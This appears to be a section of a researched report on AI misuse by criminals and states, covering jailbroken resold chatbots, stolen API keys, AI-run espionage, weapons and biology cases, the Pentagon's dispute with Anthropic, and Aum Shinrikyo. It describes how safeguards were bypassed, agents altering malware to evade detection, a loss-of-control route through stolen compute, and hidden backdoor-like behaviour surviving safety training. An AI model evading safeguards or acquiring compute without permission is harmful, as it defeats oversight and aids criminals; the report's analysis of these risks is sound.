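| Company | Leaders on extreme risk | Position on regulation | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at about 25% | Endorsed SB 53, California's later safety law | C+ |
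| OpenAI | Sam Altman sometimes warns of it, in milder terms than before | Opposed SB 1047, later endorsed an Illinois safety bill | C |
| Meta | Long dismissive, more concerned since 2025 | Opposed SB 1047 | D+ |
| xAI | Elon Musk says AI could kill everyone | Musk supported SB 1047 | F |
| Mistral | Mensch calls the warnings a distraction | Signed the EU code | F |

OpenAI came second in the Index despite opposing SB 1047, and Musk's company got a failing grade even though he supported the bill. Meta scored four times as high as Mistral, although Mistral is on the Commission's list of signatories and Meta is not.

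Leaders' belief in the danger predicts their companies' precautions better than their views on regulation do, but not reliably. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, yet his company's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous tasks in SaferAI's test. The connection also looks stronger in the Index than it is, because under one indicator companies gain marks when their leaders speak about extreme risks. Mistral therefore loses marks for Mensch's opinions, whatever precautions its engineers take.

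A developer's beliefs about risk probably matter most when a precaution is expensive and no customer asks for it. Security firms will pay for a model that can tell defence from attack, so Mistral has a reason to build one whatever Mensch believes. Hardly anyone pays for research on controlling future systems, and Mistral has published no strategy for it.

Andreessen's firm has put money into politics and helped found Leading the Future, a campaign group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules such as compulsory safety tests before release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The group's campaigning could affect catastrophic risk more than any model from Nous, because a law binds every developer it covers, including those that would otherwise take no safety measures.

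### Whether evidence changes minds

Mistral's practice changed much more between 2023 and 2026 than Mensch's language did. In September 2026 he said that the American safety debate had been a cover for his competitors' "negligence" and that Mistral had no plans to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). In the same interview, he said that AI agents with many tools can do things nobody expects and that companies need systems to contain them. He acknowledges a modest form of loss of control, but he treats it as an engineering problem and sells monitoring as part of the solution.

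Meta's shift is a closer test of whether sceptics change their minds. Its former head of global affairs compared talk of existential risk to a moral panic, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were inherently safer than closed ones. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly, and in April 2026 the company added loss of control to its safety framework. New evidence may have persuaded him. But Meta had also replaced the people in charge of its AI work, Yann LeCun, its most prominent sceptic, had left in November 2025, and the company had a commercial reason to stop giving its best models away.

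Meta came to take the danger more seriously, but its new framework is weaker in one important respect. The old version required Meta to stop development if a model reached the most dangerous level of ability, while the new one allows it to continue with mitigations.

Mistral could test Mensch's doubts about biological weapons by removing the refusals from a copy of Large 4, as anyone modifying the model can, and having specialists measure how much the modified copy helps novices plan laboratory work. Finding that it helps little would support his view, but if it helps a lot, he would find that much harder to dismiss than a warning from a competitor.

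## Xanthorox and ShinyHunters: criminals who use other people's models

A criminal who wants an AI system can train one, strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, or get access to a commercial model by paying, lying or stealing. A company may be able to block criminals from a model it runs on its own servers, but not from one they have already downloaded. If criminals trained a capable model themselves, outsiders might not know it existed.

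### What Xanthorox ran on

An anonymous developer announced the chatbot Xanthorox in October 2024 and began advertising it on criminal forums in February 2025, although the developer said it was for legitimate security research. The developer also claimed to have built the chatbot's models and to run them on private servers. An early description in the AI Incident Database accepted part of this pitch and said that Xanthorox did not rely on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Access cost $300 a month, payable in cryptocurrency.

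TrendAI's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a hands-on test of the chatbot by researchers at the security company Trend Micro. Xanthorox wrote working malicious code, but it couldn't reach the internet and lacked information about fairly recent security flaws. Its hidden instructions told the underlying model to disregard moral rules, which suggests that the model wasn't built for crime. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it named Google's Gemini Pro.

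Models often misidentify themselves, so the answer alone is weak evidence. But Google then confirmed to the researchers that Xanthorox had been using Google's models. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that the service was powered by several commercial products, including Gemini, and that Google had shut down the accounts and projects involved. Google had little reason to invent this, since it meant that criminals had got around its safeguards.

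Investigators found much the same thing inside two other services. The security firm ThreatDown analyzed Kriminal.ai and found xAI's Grok named in the code as the main model, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026). The security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of a third service, as reported in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026).

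| Service | Seller's claim | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Xanthorox | Its own models on its own servers | Gemini and other commercial products |
| Kriminal.ai | Not a jailbreak of somebody else's product | Grok, with Claude, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large also named in the code |
| Unnamed service in the Russian study | An unrestricted AI with automatic attack tools | An open-weight Mistral model with instructions to pose as unrestricted |

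The third service came close to defrauding its customers, because the attack tools it advertised did not exist and its model mostly summarised public security articles. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Kriminal.ai claimed over 2,300 active users, a figure nobody outside the company has checked.

### Flashpoint's claim about custom models

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) is more alarming. Flashpoint monitors criminal forums and chat channels, and in the first half of 2026 it counted over 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for illegal purposes. It concludes that criminals now have the skill to run custom or jailbroken models on their own machines, where outsiders can't see what they do.

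Flashpoint sells intelligence about these hidden communities, and the same report recommends that companies acquire such intelligence. The claim may still be true, but Flashpoint gives little evidence for it. It doesn't name any custom model or explain how a criminal trained one. It also groups custom models with methods of bypassing the safeguards on commercial models, so readers can't tell how common either is. The 22 million posts include advertisements that sellers repeat many times.

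Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which uses a collection of more than 100 million underground posts spanning over 15 years. They found that most criminals who adopted AI used ordinary commercial products. Beginners found AI coding tools less useful than ready-made scripts, and the main changes were in work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts and some romance scams. The study appeared in March, so it doesn't cover any later changes.

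The later evidence on Kriminal.ai and the Russian service still suggests that criminals are borrowing other people's models. But both sold access to the public, and a gang running an altered open-weight model in private would leave fewer traces, so Flashpoint could be right that more criminals are modifying models. These investigations found no criminals who had trained a capable model from scratch, which is unsurprising given the cost.

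Criminals may well shift from commercial models toward open-weight ones. Trend Micro's researchers thought criminals preferred jailbroken commercial models because the models people could run themselves were not good enough. That reason has weakened now that open-weight models trail the leading models by around half a year in hacking. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found another subscription service, Luciferus, on sale in September, so there is evidently still demand.

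### Stolen and resold access

Programs usually connect to a commercial model with an API key, a kind of password that charges usage to its owner's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in these keys. Thieves can also use the keys themselves. As Anthropic explains in its September report, a stolen key gives them computing power at someone else's expense and makes their activity look like the owner's.

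Brokers sell stolen keys to resellers, who offer cheap access and replace each key when it stops working. Some resellers also cheat their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole the buyers' login details to sell.

This trade makes AI almost free for people with little skill or money. Trend Micro investigated a low-skilled fraudster who promoted a cryptocurrency scam to about 17,000 subscribers. He used 73 Gemini keys, most likely stolen, and kept his costs near zero. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that hackers also pool accounts and exploit free trials, and that both criminals and state-backed groups rely on commercial models.

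Checking customers' identities is less effective against stolen keys, because those keys belong to customers who have already passed the check. The AI company then has to recognise the crime from the requests. According to Anthropic, resellers most often get keys that legitimate customers have exposed by accident, for example by leaving them in public code. A customer's mistake can therefore lead even a careful AI company to supply criminals.

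Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude. The criminal never reached it but did steal working keys from one AI vendor.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The largest published study of how hackers use a commercial model comes from Anthropic's own staff. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned others in that period, but the researchers chose these because the accounts had enough detail to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

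Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. They added these factors, whereas many risk formulas multiply them, which makes the whole score zero if any one factor is zero. An inexperienced user with no harmful intent who accidentally produces a dangerous attack program therefore still gets a substantial score. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

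The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. More of the later users sought help with operations inside a victim's network, rather than with preparations such as writing malware. Preparation was still much more common over the whole year. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, while 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network.

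Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. There were about 0.5 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half, and about 1.3 in the second. If Anthropic had become roughly two and a half times as likely to catch and document a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, that alone would produce the whole increase. An improvement that large in one year is possible, because Anthropic was building new detectors for serious misuse, but the study provides no way to measure it.

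The authors also tested whether more skilled people posed more risk. They removed technical skill from the score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. This means that differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 distinct methods on average and the most skilled about 20.

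Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI lets unskilled people do advanced work. But the scoring method may explain some of it. An expert who needs little help from Claude could score lower on the model's contribution than a beginner who depends on it, which would weaken the correlation even if the expert did more damage. The most skilled hackers may also avoid detection, use another company's model, or leave too little evidence to be included in the study. And the study has no comparison group from before AI, so it can't show that skill used to matter more.

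### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. In its September report, Anthropic describes several groups of Claude users whom it suspects of being affiliates. They sought money through extortion, selling stolen data, reselling access to victims' systems, and trading in payment-card records. One user also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that he had stolen from and was extorting.

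They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and gained access to an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. An affiliate broke into one software supplier and obtained data from about 200 of its customers. In part of that operation, the affiliate collected access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work.

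The group was loosely organised. Affiliates used their own tools and routines, and some specialised. One gathered credentials, while another targeted suppliers to reach their customers. Anthropic still considers them part of the same operation because their methods and aims were similar. Their professionalism varied. One French-speaking member left parts of his own system exposed and ran a shop for stolen card details under a web address that imitated the French national police.

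Anthropic can see what these people asked Claude to do but can't be certain who they were, so it calls them suspected affiliates. It is also unclear how much AI helped them, because ShinyHunters already had a reputation for large thefts and the report doesn't compare them with a similar group that didn't use AI.

### Whether AI has put criminals level with states

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals, and that they now differ more in intent than in sophistication. CyberScoop reported the finding under the headline *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Besides the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14. He also built a searchable database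 of people linked to a political movement, which would once have needed a team of programmers.

Evidence from other companies supports the claim about labour. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who used about a dozen AI agents to write and test malware in May 2026 and later deployed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its first case of criminals who it believes used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The criminals planned to use the attack against many victims at once, but Google may have prevented this by alerting the software's maker. Google inferred the use of AI partly from the style of the code, which is better evidence that AI wrote the attack program than that it found the flaw.

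But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. Of the 55 incidents in the Russian study Kommersant covers, only five involved AI acting with full or near-full autonomy, and some of those were legal research or tests that got out of hand. Anthropic also notes that none of the operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique, and that people still chose the targets and decided how to profit.

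Hughes and colleagues seem to disagree with Anthropic because they studied different people. They looked at the ordinary criminal underground and left out organised crime and states, while Anthropic selected some of the most serious users of a leading model. AI could do little for most beginners but a great deal for a small number of determined people, who matter most for catastrophic risk.

The claim is therefore convincing for break-ins that used to require many hours of skilled but familiar work, but much less so for what states can do in general. A lone criminal can't place a spy inside a company, tap an undersea cable or work on one target for years without income, and usually has no government to protect him from arrest. States can also use the same AI models, so a criminal who catches up with what a state could do in 2024 may still be well behind what states can do now.

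### How people who want money could cause a catastrophe

Extortionists differ from mass-harm groups, whose purpose is to kill, because they need victims who can pay and a financial system that can move the money. Mass death or the collapse of a country's infrastructure would destroy both, and even a much smaller disaster attracts police and intelligence services. In 2021, ransomware from the criminal group DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. DarkSide said afterward that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society.

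The Colonial case also shows why a lack of motive is not complete protection. Criminals often don't know what depends on the systems they attack, and AI can make this worse. Anthropic found that people who direct AI agents towards a general goal, such as finding valuable data, very often don't understand the network the agents are in. Some also don't care. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one extortionist who used Claude against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, in about a month.

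The more organisations a gang breaks into, the more likely it is to cause a rare accident. Suppose one break-in in a thousand disrupts something on which many lives depend. A gang that breaks into 20 organisations has about a 2% chance of causing such an accident, while one that uses AI to break into 2,000 would cause about two on average. Most of these accidents would still fall far short of a catastrophe. The danger is greatest when many victims share the same software or equipment, because one error can then affect them all at once. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of one energy company's customers. A typical home charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so switching 100,000 of them at once would change demand by 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power-station unit.

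Resale could be the most serious route, because the person who steals access may not be the one who uses it. Google reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP stole credentials through compromised software and profited from them by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs. A broker with access to a water company's systems could sell that access to a hostile state or a group intent on mass harm without knowing who the buyer was. Similarly, someone selling a jailbroken chatbot for fraud has little reason to check whether a subscriber is asking about pathogens, and a thief who obtained an unreleased model could sell it to anyone.

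Criminals could also contribute to a loss of control. They already run agents for hours or days with little supervision and with safeguards they have tried to disable. In some of Anthropic's cases, the attackers switched their AI workloads to keys stolen from the latest victim. An AI system that had escaped its developer would need to get computing power without permission, and the market in stolen keys is one possible source.

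## State programmes: spies, weapons researchers and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments, and groups working for them, can use a foreign company's model in secret, run a model on their own computers, or dictate the terms on which domestic companies supply them. An AI company can ban a secret user once it notices one, but it can't see what happens on a government's own computers. It also has much less freedom in dealing with a government that both buys from it and makes its laws.

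### Espionage with Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped a spying campaign it calls GTG-1002, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence they could use to check its account.

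By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every class of attacker it investigated start working this way. The most detailed state case in its report that month is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments regard as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 wanted military and diplomatic secrets, especially about Ukraine and military drone makers.

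Anthropic found more than 20 target organisations in the group's plans, scouting and live operations, not all of them necessarily breached. In confirmed thefts, the group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It used AI at every stage, and its staff stepped in mainly to adjust the automated routines. When security products detected one of its tools, AI agents modified the tool until it was no longer detected, which removed much of the delay that detection used to cause spies.

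Neither campaign came close to causing a catastrophe. Spies usually want the systems they enter to keep working so they can continue collecting information. But a state that breaks into a power company for information can later use the same access for sabotage, and the victim may have no warning.

### Weapons work on commercial accounts

Anthropic's report also covers six cases of work on conventional weapons.

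| Purpose | Location | Anthropic's view of who was responsible | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guided rocket and longer-range missiles | Northern Yemen | A weapons engineering cell | Fired a rocket in a test that apparently failed |
| Defence against torpedoes | China | Someone associated with a defence manufacturer | A technical proposal of over 200 pages |
| A swarm of attack drones | Russia | Freelancers, not a state body | Simulations and tests on real circuit boards |
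| Software for suppressing air defences | China | A military-industrial researcher | 12 versions of the software |
| Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Russia | A buyer at a Moscow design bureau | Tender documents and requests to suppliers |
| Intelligence on microwave weapons | China | The editor of an internal defence publication | A 23-page report for leaders |

These developers' links to a state vary a lot. The drone builders said they had funding from Russia's defence ministry, which Anthropic could not verify, and they also did ordinary civilian programming. They designed their drone swarm to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The air-defence researcher had links to the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences and, partway through the project, changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

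None of these weapons could kill millions of people by itself. The software for suppressing air defences is the most worrying, because a war over Taiwan could draw in two nuclear powers. Anthropic can't tell how much any of the programmes gained, because it saw only the work they did with Claude.

### The five biology cases

Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions and some scientific details in its five biology cases. It describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

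| Subject | Institutional link | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute | A filter blocked the first requests, but Claude later helped edit research papers |
| Bird flu in mammals | A credible research institution | Weeks of help from weaker models, with limited benefit |
| Viruses related to smallpox | A state-associated laboratory | Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
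| Animal venoms, mainly for new medicines | A state-supported programme | The work went ahead largely unblocked |
| Redesigned toxins | A national research programme | The work went ahead largely unblocked, and the researcher asked for vague wording in progress reports |

Anthropic was suspicious partly because the users hid their identities and locations. Some of this may have been innocent, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in these countries and any scientist there has to disguise the connection to use it. The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain that way, although a laboratory might also want to protect unpublished work.

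Well-meaning researchers can still contribute to harm, since a government can use their results in ways they never learn about. Most scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

In a separate 30-day review of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have been used for either medicine or weapons. Cutting off every such institution would block mostly harmless work. Anthropic proposes to check users' identities and institutions and give trusted scientists more access. The company has a commercial interest in this proposal, which would let it keep selling its strongest biology models, but a filter can't reliably distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project using only the text of a request.

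The chikungunya case also shows a weakest-link risk among AI companies. The researchers used a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's safeguards had worked on the most dangerous requests, but the platform's customers lost access only to one company's answers. In the bird flu case, by contrast, the filters confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which probably reduced the help available.

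### Models that states run themselves

A ban matters less to a programme that has its own model. The researcher who wrote the air-defence software used Claude alongside a model hosted on an internal network, and connected the software to the internal model. Anthropic could close the Claude accounts but had no control over the internal model.

Mali's government made a similar switch. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports that one consultant to the country's security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects mobile phone data and compiles files on people. After Anthropic banned the account, the government ran the system locally on other models. Open-weight models trail the leading models by months, so a government loses little quality by switching.

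Other governments have adapted or trained models for military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them. The training data included only about 100,000 military dialogues, and Reuters could not confirm how capable the tool was.

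The Guardian and the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training a model on intercepted Palestinian conversations to answer questions about people under surveillance. The unit had tried to collect about 100 billion words of Arabic. The journalists could not establish whether it had deployed the model.

The American military runs a commercial model in much the same way. According to undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic hands over a finished version called Claude Gov and then can't see the military's requests, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic's rules for military use are therefore only promises in a contract.

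### The Pentagon's terms

Those promises became the subject of a public dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

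On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

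Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to take part in lethal decisions without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also pointed out that both restrictions were already in force when the military gave it a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations an elected government may carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government or turn down its business, but the military must be able to depend on a supplier whose product is essential to a mission. Officials also feared that Anthropic might change how Claude behaved. They cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's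 use in an operation abroad. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

### Two laws and two rulings

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic. On September 25, two of three judges on a federal appeals panel in Washington ruled against the company in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026). The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws.

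| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier needs a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
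| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin noted that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo. The government no longer relied on its claim that Anthropic had hidden access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The only remaining factor specific to Anthropic was that officials did not trust it, partly because of its statements in the press. Lin thought officials' behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

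The appeals court focused on future versions of Claude, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the military can't keep using an old one forever. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. The court also noted that Claude's restrictions had already kept it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

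The evidence supports Anthropic about models already in service, but the Pentagon has a reasonable concern about new ones. The Pentagon tests every new version, which should reveal an openly restricted model but could miss one trained to misbehave only in rare circumstances. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. However, this is a reason to distrust every AI supplier, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out the one that had stated its restrictions openly.

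Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 law. On October 13, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

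The case also affects other developers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reasoning may apply to more than contract terms, since the majority treated restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk. A company should be able to refuse to help with biological weapons without risking the label, because making them is a crime under American law and so falls outside "all lawful uses". But it might be less willing to keep a restriction on something dangerous but legal.

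### What divergent goals means

A state has divergent goals when what it wants conflicts with the safety of people elsewhere. It need not be reckless, since it may keep excellent control of its AI and use it to hurt others. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese religious affairs intelligence office that replaced many teams of analysts and uses an AI assistant to help produce thousands of investigations a month. The assistant appears to do what its operators want. Making it more reliable and obedient would reduce the risk of losing control but make life worse for the people under investigation.

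The term applies to democracies too. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence. Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed two restrictions, but they agreed on these uses, which a foreign government might find very threatening.

A state can also accept some risk of losing control of its AI to avoid losing a race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful military programme has a 1% chance of losing control and a 30% chance of falling behind a rival, while a hurried one has a 5% chance of losing control and a 10% chance of falling behind. Hurrying raises the first risk by 4 percentage points and lowers the second by 20, so it makes sense to any government that considers defeat more than a fifth as bad as losing control. A country with no stake in the race gets only the extra 4 points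 of risk. If the rival hurries too, both sides' chances of defeat may return to 30%, leaving each with a higher risk of losing control and no advantage.

Advice about safety may not change such a decision, because the government could fully understand the danger and still prefer it to defeat. It would slow down only if it believed that its rival would too.

### Secrecy and discipline

Secrecy could make a state programme less careful, since it keeps out independent reviewers and can prevent staff from learning about earlier accidents. Military discipline might make it more careful, because armed forces are used to strict procedures, security checks and drills. There is little public evidence about military AI, so the best way to test these effects is to look at older technology.

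The American and Soviet navies both ran nuclear reactors on submarines in great secrecy. The US Navy says it has never had a reactor accident. The Soviet navy had several, including a cooling failure on K-19 in 1961 that gave crew members fatal doses of radiation, and an explosion on K-431 in 1985 that killed ten people. Secrecy and military rank can't explain the difference, because both navies had them. The American programme had a powerful central office that controlled reactor design and crew training, while the Soviet navy rushed its early nuclear submarines into service to catch up. Secrecy did add to the danger at Chernobyl, where the operators didn't know what an accident near Leningrad in 1975 had revealed about their type of reactor.

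Secrecy also affects how fast rivals race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. They found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities, because a team that knows the contest is close has more reason to take risks. In practice, though, ignorance can also make governments race harder. In the late 1950s, American officials who could not see the Soviet missile programme feared that it was far ahead and sped up their own, although the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

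The limited evidence on AI suggests that discipline in state programmes is uneven. Anthropic says some of the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude came from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military and was analysing footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras. It says requests forwarded by DeepSeek included working passwords for a Russian government database. If this is right, people doing sensitive state work accidentally revealed secrets to an American company because they trusted a commercial chatbot. Staff who are careless with secrets, even though their employers punish them for losing them, may be no more careful with a dangerous model.

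The Pentagon's record is also mixed. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and has outside cloud companies help test each new version of Claude, which is more scrutiny than most customers apply. But it admitted procedural errors in designating the company a risk, and Lin found no record of which milder measures it had considered, although the law required it to decide that none was reasonably available. Hegseth made the designation within days of a public quarrel, whereas the vetting had no deadline. A military AI programme that fell behind a rival would face similar pressure to skip steps, and secrecy would make it harder for courts or other outsiders to notice.

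## Aum Shinrikyo and Biopreparat: what past weapons programmes show about motive and means

The five kinds of actor do not include people who want large numbers of strangers to die. The extortionists described earlier need living victims who can pay, and governments usually want to survive the wars they prepare for. Groups that want mass death have neither reason for restraint, yet hardly any have come close to obtaining a weapon that could kill thousands.

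In the late twentieth century, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, wanted to bring on the apocalypse but repeatedly failed to make biological weapons. In the same period, the Soviet organisation Biopreparat developed them on an industrial scale for a government that had no wish to end the world.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Chizuo Matsumoto, later known as Shoko Asahara, founded Aum as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the group had about 4,000 members by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

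Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions and won very few votes. By then members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave, as well as a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. Bleek suggests that each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for those involved to back out.

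The cult concentrated on anthrax and botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* counts at least nine attempted biological attacks, all of which failed. The targets included Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace and two American naval bases. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Aum used its supposed toxin even though earlier tests on mice had shown no effects.

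Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons. In 1994 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill judges hearing a case against the cult. The judges survived, but eight other people died. On March 20, 1995, they released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring about 5,800.

### Why Aum failed at biology

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed senior members of the cult in prison for a 2011 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Danzig's team blamed the failures partly on the wrong kind of expertise. Endo had studied viruses, but the work required experience growing bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

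Aum was also badly managed. Its leaders ran the weapons projects themselves and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he had little reliable information about what worked. Fear of the police also disrupted the work. When officers arrested three leaders for land fraud in 1990, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. Three years later, neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

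Bleek thinks Aum probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium, and would have faced several more obstacles if it had. Asahara instead decided that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

Danzig and colleagues were less reassured, because Aum kept trying until something worked. Fox News' *Study* reports their view that other terrorists, given time for trial and error, are likely to succeed too. This is a reasonable warning about one determined group but weak evidence about groups in general. Researchers studied Aum closely because it eventually succeeded with sarin, and a cult that lost interest after its second failure might have left nothing to study.

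### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

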